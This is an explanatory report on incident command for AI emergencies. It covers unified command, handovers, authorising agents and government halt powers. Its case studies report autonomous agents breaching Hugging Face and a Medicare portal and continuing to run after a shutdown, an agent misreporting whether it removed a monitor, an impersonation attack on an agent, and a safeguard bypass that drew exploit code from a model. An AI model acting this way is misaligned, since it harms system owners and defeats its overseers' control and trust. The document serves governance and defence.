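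A company at least partly controls the conditions for success. A developer's engineers share an employer, a vocabulary and a set of tools, and can rehearse a halt every month. But the demands will be less familiar, since few of them have ever had to shut down a system that most customers wanted to keep. To test whether a designated commander helps, a company could run the same simulated incident with and without one, and compare how long each team takes to halt the system and how many conflicting orders it gives.

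## Command shared by several organisations

A developer's incident commander can give orders only to the developer's own staff. In the hospital example, a cloud company runs the servers, the hospital network holds the accounts its assistant uses, and a regulator may influence what the law allows. Emergency services face the same problem when a fire crosses a county line, and they deal with it through unified command.

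### How unified command works

Under NIMS, the members of a unified command do the commander's job together, instead of a single commander. FEMA recommends a unified command when several organisations have authority over an incident, and says membership depends on the circumstances. The National Response Team, a group of federal agencies that plans for oil and chemical spills, sets stricter criteria. A member needs legal authority or an assigned responsibility for the incident, a major part of the response to manage, and the resources to take part. Its representative must be available day and night and able to commit staff and money without seeking approval from head office. Other organisations work through the liaison officer.

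The members first tell one another what their organisations must do and what they legally cannot do, then agree on objectives and rank them. Suppose a chemical warehouse is burning beside a river. The fire service wants to pour water on it, and the environmental agency wants to keep contaminated water out of the river. Under separate commands, each could do its own job well while undermining the other's work. A unified command has to choose, perhaps by letting the unoccupied warehouse burn while crews protect the houses next door.

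That choice goes into a single incident action plan, usually covering the next 12 or 24 hours. One Operations chief carries out the plan, so crews don't get contradictory orders from two agencies. The members normally pick the chief from the organisation most heavily involved, and the others can supply deputies. Because each member keeps its own legal authority, the fire chief cannot waive the environmental agency's rules.

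NIMS relies on the members to reach agreement. If they can't, the National Response Team's guidance normally leaves the decision to the member whose organisation has primary legal authority over the disputed issue. If the law doesn't clearly give that authority to one of them, the members have to refer the dispute to their superiors, which takes time.

The alternative to shared command is a single lead agency, which appoints the commander while the others assist. This is quicker, and it is clear who is accountable. But the lead agency gains no new powers, so a health regulator in charge of an AI incident would still need the developer's engineers to change a filter. A single lead suits incidents where one organisation already holds most of the controls, such as a fault in software that the hospital network wrote and runs itself.

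### BP and the Deepwater Horizon spill

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. American rules on oil spills bring the company responsible into the response, so BP's managers sat in the unified command with the Coast Guard, other federal agencies and the affected states. But the Coast Guard's on-scene coordinator had the final say and could legally direct BP's work.

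In practice, the coordinator depended on BP for the most important job, closing a well about 1,500 metres below the surface. BP had the engineers and could get the drilling rigs and remotely operated submarines, and the government had nothing comparable. When people demanded that the government push BP aside, Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, asked what it would replace BP with.

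The national commission President Obama appointed to investigate the spill concluded in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, that the government had been unprepared to oversee the work on the well. The offshore drilling regulator had staff alongside BP's engineers in Houston, but in the first weeks they mostly checked BP's procedures for hazards. They did not suggest other methods or press BP on whether its own were likely to work.

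Oversight became more demanding once Energy Secretary Steven Chu and a team of government scientists got involved. When BP closed a new cap over the well on 15 July, the pressure was lower than hoped, a possible sign that oil was escaping into the surrounding rock. Officials considered reopening the well. A US Geological Survey scientist modelled the readings overnight and showed that an intact well could produce them, so the cap stayed shut. The government could contribute to that decision because it had the data and someone who could interpret them.

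Earlier, it had lacked good data on how much oil was escaping. For weeks the official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, but the government's final estimate of the initial flow was 62,000. The commission thought the low figures might have hampered attempts to stop the leak. BP had a financial interest in a low number, because federal penalties rose with every barrel. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress over what it had disclosed about the flow rate.

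The commission also found that state and local officials had resisted the federal plan. They were used to the Stafford Act, under which the federal government supports a state's response, whereas the law on oil spills put the federal government in charge. Some set up their own operations and competed for floating barriers. A 2011 Coast Guard review also criticised the planning before the spill. It is therefore better for organisations to learn who outranks whom before they join a unified command.

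An AI developer would be in much the same position as BP. Nobody else knows the model as well or can change it as quickly, so excluding the developer would leave the others with few options besides cutting off the model. But if the developer supplies all the evidence about its own model, it can also shape every decision based on that evidence. It would be sensible to give the developer a seat only if the other members get the logs directly and at least one employs people who can read them.

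### The federal group for cyber incidents

For major cyber incidents, the United States uses a looser arrangement called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. It is based on Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Obama signed in 2016. The FBI leads the investigation of the attacker, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads technical help to the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. The organisation under attack manages the effects on its own business. CISA's December 2024 draft update of the national response plan kept these four lines of work.

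A group forms when White House committees order it or when two or more of the agencies concerned ask for one. It can include state governments and private companies, and the White House first included companies in 2021, during the response to attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. The group coordinates the agencies but does not command them, because the directive leaves every agency's authority unchanged and each agency keeps control of its own assets unless it agrees otherwise.

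The directive would fit an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers on a large scale. It fits other AI emergencies badly, because it defines a cyber incident by the danger to computers, networks and the information on them. If the hospital assistant sent patients to the wrong wards through bad judgement, with every computer working as designed, that probably would not count as a cyber incident, and someone would have to set up a joint response from scratch.

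### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

The breach of Hugging Face involved two organisations that did not know they were dealing with the same incident. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials without knowing where the attack had come from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model, and said that the company had told law enforcement.

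OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies then realised, four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the intrusion ended, that they were probably investigating the same incident. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) adds that somebody had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed.

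A standing joint command might have shortened what followed the intrusion, though not the intrusion itself, which Hugging Face ended alone. The companies were already in contact on 17 July, while the agents were still active. With an agreed way to compare evidence, they could have used the server name to identify OpenAI's involvement that day. Two days' warning might have prevented the events of 19 July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and OpenAI's staff began stopping the evaluation more than five and a half hours after the alert.

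Hugging Face might have hesitated, though, because a victim may not want to show its evidence to a suspect. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the company had suspected a frontier lab. A neutral member, such as a government agency, could compare the two sets of records without showing either company the other's.

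A joint command would also not have helped until OpenAI recognised that it had an incident. One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May. On 27 June, staff on call traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another. All this happened inside OpenAI, and nobody would have convened the other members over an alert that the company itself had dismissed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some of these signals should have prompted an earlier response. The company has since promised to specify who decides on halts, containment, notices to affected parties and restarts.

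Hugging Face also needed a looser regime and could not get one in time. Its staff tried to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face could have been vetted beforehand under a joint arrangement, which would have taken little effort and helped in an attack from any source.

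OpenAI took longer to stop the agents everywhere than to connect the two investigations. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Perez describes this difficulty with the six halt sites, where a stop at one may leave activity running at another.

Afterwards OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. Even a candid company should not set the scope of an outside inquiry into its own conduct. A joint command could set it instead.

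### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, the organisation that owned the breached system did not know for almost three months. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

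| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
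| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI had sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email described a security vulnerability, and the company said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach a few days after his office heard of it and said nobody was believed to have lost personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

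A joint command could have done little about the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. Only better monitoring would have shortened that period. But a joint command could have prevented most of the 38-day delay that followed. With a named contact on each side and a reporting deadline, OpenAI could have reached the right official on 12 August, and that official would have known whom else to tell.

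Australia already had a body that could coordinate a response, the National Office of Cyber Security. After criminals stole the data of about 12.9 million people from the prescription company MediSecure, the office learned of the theft on 15 May 2024 and coordinated the government's work until 30 September, according to Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*. In 2026, another part of the government had information for nine days before the same office received it.

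The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but had not been designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. Staff treated the email as a report of a vulnerability to fix, which was correct but incomplete, so nobody considered early on what it meant that a company's agent had broken in by itself. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. By 10 November the government had decided to require reports of AI breaches and create a regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

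A reporting duty is simpler than a joint command and would have fixed most of what went wrong here, because the direct harm was small and had ended long before September. A joint command is worth the added complexity when organisations have to act together while the harm continues.

### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

The question also arises with driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's taxis treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and that a surge in these requests had caused a backlog. Some cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo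 suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's routine operation depended on human approval, and the emergency multiplied the requests for it. If 300 cars send requests at once, each request takes a minute to answer and 30 people are on duty, the last car waits ten minutes. The city could see the blocked streets, but Waymo controlled the cars.

California had already passed a law for such cases, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. An emergency response official can now send a company an electronic message, called an emergency geofencing message, that marks out an area. Under the statute, as published by FindLaw, the company has two minutes to send its fleet an instruction to leave or avoid the area, though the cars may take longer to clear the streets. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its regulations, the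 official decides how long the restriction lasts and can extend it.

ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Police and firefighters can use an override to immobilise or move a car themselves, and the manufacturer has to train them. A company that ignores a geofencing message risks permit restrictions or suspension, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

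The local official decides where the cars may not go, the company works out how to move them, and the state enforces the rule, so nobody has to negotiate at the scene. This is not unified command, because the company has no vote. The arrangement is acceptable because the order is narrow and temporary, and a mistaken one mostly costs the company fares and strands some passengers. The same method would be much riskier for an order to open patient records.

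The rule would have helped only partly in December. The city could have kept more taxis from entering the dark streets, but a car already waiting for Waymo's staff to answer might have been unable to leave. Firefighters could have used the override to move single cars, but they could hardly have moved dozens during a power cut. For an order to work, the company also needs enough staff, or cars that need less help. Anyone else who holds a control over an AI system has the same obligation to be able to carry out the orders they may receive.

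### Seats and deadlocks in an AI incident

Suppose the hospital network's assistant starts moving patients without approval, and the developer finds signs of the same fault at other customers. By the National Response Team's tests, the developer joins the command because it can change the model, and the hospital network joins because it is responsible for the patients. The cloud host needs to join if the response involves isolating servers or preserving the evidence on them, but can otherwise send a liaison. A regulator belongs in the command if it has legal power over one of the decisions, and should otherwise advise. An outside victim such as Hugging Face would qualify too, because it controls the systems under attack.

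The members would agree on an objective, such as stopping unapproved transfers without losing track of any patient, and appoint one Operations chief to decide the order of the work. If the cloud host shut down the servers before the network had printed its bed list, staff would lose the assistant and the record of what it had done.

Now suppose the developer wants to halt the model for every customer, while the hospitals want to keep it until morning. The rule of deferring to whoever has primary authority needs translating, because the law seldom says who has it. The EU AI Act, for example, gives developers and deployers separate duties, but a list of duties does not settle an argument at 3 a.m. The members could agree on something like this in their contracts:

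| Disputed question | Who decides after ten minutes without agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether to halt the model for all customers | The developer, which must first warn hospitals unless the harm is too urgent |
| Whether the assistant keeps planning beds while the model runs | The hospital network, unless the fault endangers people outside it, in which case planning stops |
| Whether to disconnect or restart the servers | The cloud host, after copying the logs if there is time |
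| Whether to loosen a safeguard | Nobody; the existing limit stays until everyone responsible for it agrees |

A regulator with the legal power to do so could overrule any of these decisions. If the regulator did not answer, the table would still apply and the response could continue.

The first row is the hardest to defend, since it lets the developer switch off a service that patients need. But the developer can do that anyway, and forcing it to run a model that it believes is dangerous would be worse. The warning protects the hospitals, as does a manual system they can switch to. The last row also has a drawback. If each of four members independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a relaxation within ten minutes, all four will agree in that time only 66% of the time. The members should consent in advance to relaxations that a hospital can foresee, such as reserving beds directly.

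Even ten minutes is too long for some incidents. Gruetzemacher recommends preset automatic cut-offs for accidents, such as agents interacting faster than people can follow, and deliberate, authorised escalation when a system is working to evade control. A joint command can manage the escalation, but its members have to agree on the automatic cut-offs beforehand and let them operate without a meeting.

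A large developer may have thousands of deployers and cannot send a representative to a separate command for each. Small deployers cannot keep someone available day and night. When one fault affects many hospitals, it would be more practical for a health authority or industry body to represent them all in one command, while each hospital keeps the power to halt its own assistant.

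## Handing command from one holder to the next

Command of an incident may change hands because the incident outlasts the night engineer's shift, a fault at one hospital turns out to affect forty, or a public authority arrives with legal powers that the developer lacks. At each change, the outgoing commander may forget to pass something on, and staff may be unsure whose orders to follow. The Incident Command System (ICS) has a transfer of command procedure for these changes. It is designed for human staff, so it needs additions when AI agents also take orders.

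### The five steps

FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview*, part of a course on ICS, lists common reasons for a transfer. The law may require another agency to take over, the incident may become more complex, the commander may need relief or have a family emergency, or the responsible executive may order a change. An older FEMA handout, *Transfer of Command*, sets out what the two commanders then do:

1. The incoming commander assesses the situation, together with the current commander if at all possible.
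2. The current commander briefs the incoming one, preferably face to face.
3. The incoming commander chooses a time for the transfer.
4. At that time, headquarters, the senior staff and everyone else working on the incident receive notice of the change.
5. The incoming commander may give the outgoing one another job on the incident.

The briefing covers what has happened, the objectives, the current plan, who is doing what, which resources are on order, and how the incident might develop. It also covers the delegation of authority, so the new commander knows the limits of the job. A standard form, ICS 201, has space for the objectives, a sketch map, current actions, the organisation and the resources. The first commander can fill it in from the start, which helps because a tired commander will not remember everything at the handover.

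The third step serves as the incoming commander's acceptance. An incoming commander who does not yet understand the incident can delay the transfer, and the outgoing commander stays in charge until the chosen time. Announcing that time prevents a period when nobody is in command or two people are. FEMA's *Transfer of Command*, a training page with the same title as the handout, tells responders to state and record the change clearly. It adds that the outgoing commander may stay on as a member of a unified command. Their presence helps even after a good briefing, because some questions occur to the new commander only later.

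According to *Transfer of Command*, an article in the trade magazine Fire Engineering, crews often cannot follow every step when handing over command. Under FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, the current command decides how to carry out the transfer, but it should always include a briefing and notice to all personnel. When time is short, those are the two steps to keep.

FEMA gives a more qualified newcomer three options: take command if the agency's guidelines provide for it, leave the current commander in place and monitor how well command is working, or ask a higher level of government for a more qualified commander. At a fire, the newcomer may know more about fires in general but at first knows less about this one. If command passed automatically, it would also change hands every time a more senior chief arrived, often before the crews had heard about the change. A vice-president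 who joins a call about a misbehaving AI model should likewise read the incident record first, then decide whether taking over is worth the disruption.

### Whether structured handovers prevent errors

The most useful evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. In the I-PASS study, nine hospitals in the United States and Canada trained junior doctors on children's wards to hand over each patient in a fixed order: how ill the patient was, a summary of the case, what needed doing, and what might go wrong. The receiving doctor then repeated the main points.

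*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared errors in the six months before the handover training and the six months after it, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient, much the same as before.

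A before-and-after study cannot rule out that the hospitals were improving anyway. The researchers reduced that risk by starting the programme at different times in different hospitals and comparing the same months of the year. Harm that doctors could not have prevented did not change significantly, which suggests that the patients had not simply become easier to treat. But the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the training had happened, and three of the nine hospitals saw no significant improvement. Excluding one hospital where errors fell unusually sharply, the overall reduction would have been about 17%. The programme combined workshops, observation and a publicity campaign, so the study cannot show how much the fixed order contributed.

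*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) reports less encouraging results from a randomised trial in Vancouver. Nine medical teams received a 45-minute lesson on handovers, and nine others carried on as usual. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients to the night doctor. Errors affected 4.8% of the patients they handed over, against 4.1% in the other group. This is only weak evidence against structured handovers, because it rests on 20 errors. The trained teams' risk of error could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly three times that of the other teams, a range that includes an improvement as large as the one in the I-PASS study. The training was also shorter than in the I-PASS study, and only about half of the trained teams' handovers took place face to face.

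Changing the person in charge may itself carry a risk. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, a review of studies in which one anaesthetist replaced another during surgery, found a clear association between handovers and harm to patients. The handovers may not have caused the harm, because all the studies were observational and long operations probably involve both more handovers and more complications. Most of the studies also recorded that the staff had changed but little about what they told one another. The finding is still a reason to avoid needless transfers. A fixed briefing takes a few minutes, so it is worth using in an AI incident even though the evidence for it is incomplete.

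### The briefing for an AI incident

The ICS form has no dedicated space for software permissions, so a briefing about an AI system needs some further entries. Suppose the hospital network's night commander hands over at 7 a.m., about six hours after the earthquake:

| Entry | What the night commander might write |
|---|---|
| Current regime | The assistant reserves beds directly at six hospitals and drafts no drug orders. One doctor approves each transfer. |
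| Changes already made | 1:20 a.m.: the network switched on direct reservations. 1:50 a.m.: the developer loosened the privacy filter. The duty engineer has a copy of the routine settings. |
| Actions still in progress | 14 patients are in ambulances. The assistant is holding 9 beds for patients who have not yet left. |
| Credentials issued | 46 volunteers have temporary log-ins. The assistant has a key that lets it change the bed register. |
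| Evidence preserved | The privacy officer holds a copy of the logs up to 6:30 a.m., on a drive that the assistant cannot reach. |
| Expiry times | Volunteers' log-ins end at noon. Direct reservations end at 1:15 p.m. |

The actions in progress are the easiest entry to miss because they do not appear in a list of settings. A new commander who switched off direct reservations at 7:05 might assume that the assistant had stopped affecting patients, even though 14 of them were still on the road. The network could replace the sketch map with a diagram of every system the assistant can reach.

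A transfer of command should not reset the expiry time of emergency permissions. If the night commander had stayed until 1 p.m., the successor would have had 15 minutes before the permission expired to understand the situation and gather the new evidence that a renewal requires. Commanders should avoid handing over so close to an expiry. The assistant can draft the briefing, but commanders should check the entries against the systems themselves, because an AI agent has already given its user a false account of whether it had removed a monitor.

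This briefing and a read-back of the main points may be enough when one on-call engineer hands over to another at the same company. A transfer from a company to a public authority is harder, because the authority will still depend on the company's engineers, as the Coast Guard depended on BP's. The fifth ICS step helps because the company's commander can become Operations chief and carry out the authority's decisions.

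The authority and the company also have to agree on which decisions the authority will take over. The authority might decide whether to halt the model for every customer but leave bed planning to the hospitals. If the announcement mentions only the first, a hospital may assume that the government is now managing its beds. A named official should also confirm when the authority takes over. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, sent to a tip-off address, informed the Australian agency but did not establish who there would take charge. Until an official accepts command, the company should act as if it is still in command.

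### When a person takes over from the AI system

Research on automated cars gives some idea of how people take over from a machine. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. They measured the time from a warning or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so drivers partly take longer because they can. Other differences matter more for safety:

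| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A visual warning alone, compared with a sound or vibration | 1.41 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for warnings, closed eyes and traffic each come from five studies or fewer.

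Designing for the average driver would leave some people without enough time to take over from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that a minority of drivers need much longer than the mean. Researchers often allow seven seconds, which may be too short. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer of perhaps two to three times that length. A very early warning can also fail, because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

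Danger can continue to grow after the driver has taken control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads in cars whose drivers were supposed to be supervising throughout. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They calculated how soon the two would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of the cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on average. Some of this is unavoidable, since a gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, but a system still should not treat the driver's first touch of the controls as the end of the handover.

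A bed manager who takes over from the hospital's AI assistant has to find out where dozens of patients are, which takes minutes. If drills showed that managers needed ten minutes, applying the driving ratio in Liang and colleagues' review would mean warning them 30 to 40 minutes before the handover. That ratio is only a starting point for hospitals, and an emergency may not allow that much notice.

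The manager also cannot work at the assistant's pace, which averages one task every 18 seconds if it handles 2,000 in a ten-hour night. The network therefore has to reduce the work before handing it over, for example by suspending record summaries, holding transfers that can be delayed and listing the patients who cannot wait. The warning should be audible, and the assistant should keep the bed list current until the manager confirms the takeover. If the assistant itself is the suspected cause, the manager should work from a list it cannot alter. Since drivers were faster the second time, managers should practise taking over before they need to.

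### Telling AI agents who is in charge

Firefighters can learn about a new commander by radio. Announcing the change to an AI agent adds a message to its context, the text that holds its instructions, earlier messages and the results of its actions, but does not remove the old orders. If the night commander told the agent to reserve beds without asking, and the day commander wants to approve each reservation, the context contains both instructions and the agent may follow the wrong one. It may also have passed the old instruction on to other agents.

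Developers train models to rank conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates an October 2026 revision of the company's rules for its models, describes a "Chain of Command" that ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user. This ranking helps when a hospital employee contradicts the developer. But the night and day commanders would have the same rank, so the ranking would not identify which of them was on duty.

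The announcement of a transfer may also be false. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an impostor who adopted the display name of an agent's owner. The agent checked the account's permanent ID and detected the deception. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where the agent, with no record of the first attempt, accepted the name and prepared its own shutdown. Putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions would partly solve this, but somebody would then have to update the ID at every transfer of command.

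Checking authority outside the model, at the point where an action takes effect, is safer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends digital tokens that name both the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it, so that the agent no longer acts under the person's own log-in. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes credentials that expire on a set date and that people can revoke sooner. In *Provable Authority* (2026), an organisation keeps a versioned record of who holds which authority, and software checks that record before each transaction and then issues a single-use credential.

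At the hospital network, an executive would enter the day commander in such a record at 7 a.m. The bed register would then reject any reservation made on the night commander's authority unless the day commander had renewed the permission. The assistant might still follow an old instruction, but its request would fail. The day commander should review the briefing and renew the necessary permissions before 7 a.m., because revoking everything at once could cancel beds for patients already in ambulances. For an hour after the transfer, both commanders could keep the power to halt the assistant, as long as only one of them could loosen its limits.

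*Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls for checking an agent's identity and authority at each action, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that revoking a permission during a long task must interrupt the agents working on it. If the software checked only every few minutes, a fast agent could take thousands of actions after losing its authority. But checking at every action would make the bed register depend on a connection that an earthquake might cut. The network has to decide beforehand what the assistant may do without that connection.

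When agents give work to other agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each agent pass on no more authority than the responsible person intended, and that every handoff preserve the chain back to that person. The network could then find and revoke everything that depended on the night commander's authority. Without such limits, an agent that had lost a permission could ask another agent that still had it to act instead. The second agent might well comply, because developers do not generally train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has authority to give it.

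These methods leave several problems unsolved. A valid credential shows which account sent an order, but the account may be stolen or its owner deceived. Anyone who can edit the record of authority can appoint a commander. Requiring two people to approve each edit would make that power harder to abuse, but it would also delay the replacement of a commander who had collapsed.

If a company and a public authority keep separate records, each naming its own commander, an agent could receive two valid orders that conflict. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on AI assistants, lists such conflicts among the problems for future work. Until researchers have a better answer, the two organisations should agree on which commander the agent will obey before either gives it an order.

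Credentials also don't stop the assistant from following an old order that it still has permission to carry out. Suppose the night commander told the assistant to send children to one hospital, and by morning that hospital is full. Sending another child there is still permitted, so every check will pass. The network could restart the assistant when command changes hands, with a new context based on the briefing. That would remove the old priority, but also anything useful from the night that nobody had written down.

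## Government power to order a change

A public authority that takes command of an AI incident also needs legal power over the system, and few laws provide it. When American officials wanted to restrict two AI models in June 2026, they used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

### The June 2026 directive

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend all access to both models for foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees.

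According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models available.

The government never published the directive, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

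There is a reasonable case for acting on that report. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On a Friday evening, officials could not easily tell whether Amazon's method opened one small gap in the safeguards or many. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and a needless halt would have done little harm.

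Anthropic's main objection was that the halt prevented almost no harm. The bypass essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Every model Anthropic later tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have used another model. Anthropic also said that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases.

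Those tests came from a company with an interest in restoring its product, but the Commerce Department's testing centre also examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. This evidence counts more against the length of the suspension than against its first few hours. Officials could reasonably have asked for a pause while somebody measured the gap, but the controls lasted 18 days.

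The directive also changed the wrong setting. Export controls restrict people by nationality, but a way around a safeguard works equally well for American and foreign criminals. An order to block the method, or to send all requests about software security to a weaker model until Anthropic had blocked it, would have addressed the danger without affecting most users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company carry out a similar order more narrowly, but they would not fix a faulty safeguard.

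### How access returned

On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the model users got back was slightly more restricted than before.

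The Commerce Department declared the emergency, chose the restriction and decided when to end it. Anthropic only carried out the order. No law set the conditions for restoring access, so the two sides had to negotiate them. By the end, Anthropic had also promised to give the government early access to new models, to share information about bypasses quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

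Anthropic describes these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation, and they may well be useful. But a company whose best product is offline is in a weak position to refuse a request. If an order doesn't include conditions for lifting it, an official can ask for more than a repair.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No AI law required such approval. An executive order issued earlier in June had set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release, and it stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Later that month, OpenAI also delayed a model, under protest, after the government requested it under voluntary agreements.

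LawAI, a legal research organisation, objects that the government had to improvise the June directive from powers not designed for frontier AI, and that the company received no due process. It takes no position on whether the directive was wise, but it wants Congress to legislate. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it also wants a statutory process, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

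### What existing laws allow

Seven of the forty laws, standards and company frameworks in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement to stop something, but only three apply that requirement to an AI system in operation: the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four are two Chinese measures on AI services, a newer Korean law and California's law on labelling AI-made content. They provide for suspending a service, revoking a licence or ordering a company to end a violation. The survey leaves out laws such as vehicle codes, which regulate an activity rather than the AI used in it, and several of the laws it covers are not yet in force.

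The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several parties:

| Article | Who acts | What they can or must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | A person whom the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | Interrupt it with a stop button or similar control, which the provider must build in |
| 26 | The deployer | Suspend its own use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may still create a risk, and tell the provider or distributor and the national authority |
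| 79 | The national market surveillance authority | Require the company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, normally within 15 working days at most, and step in if it does not |
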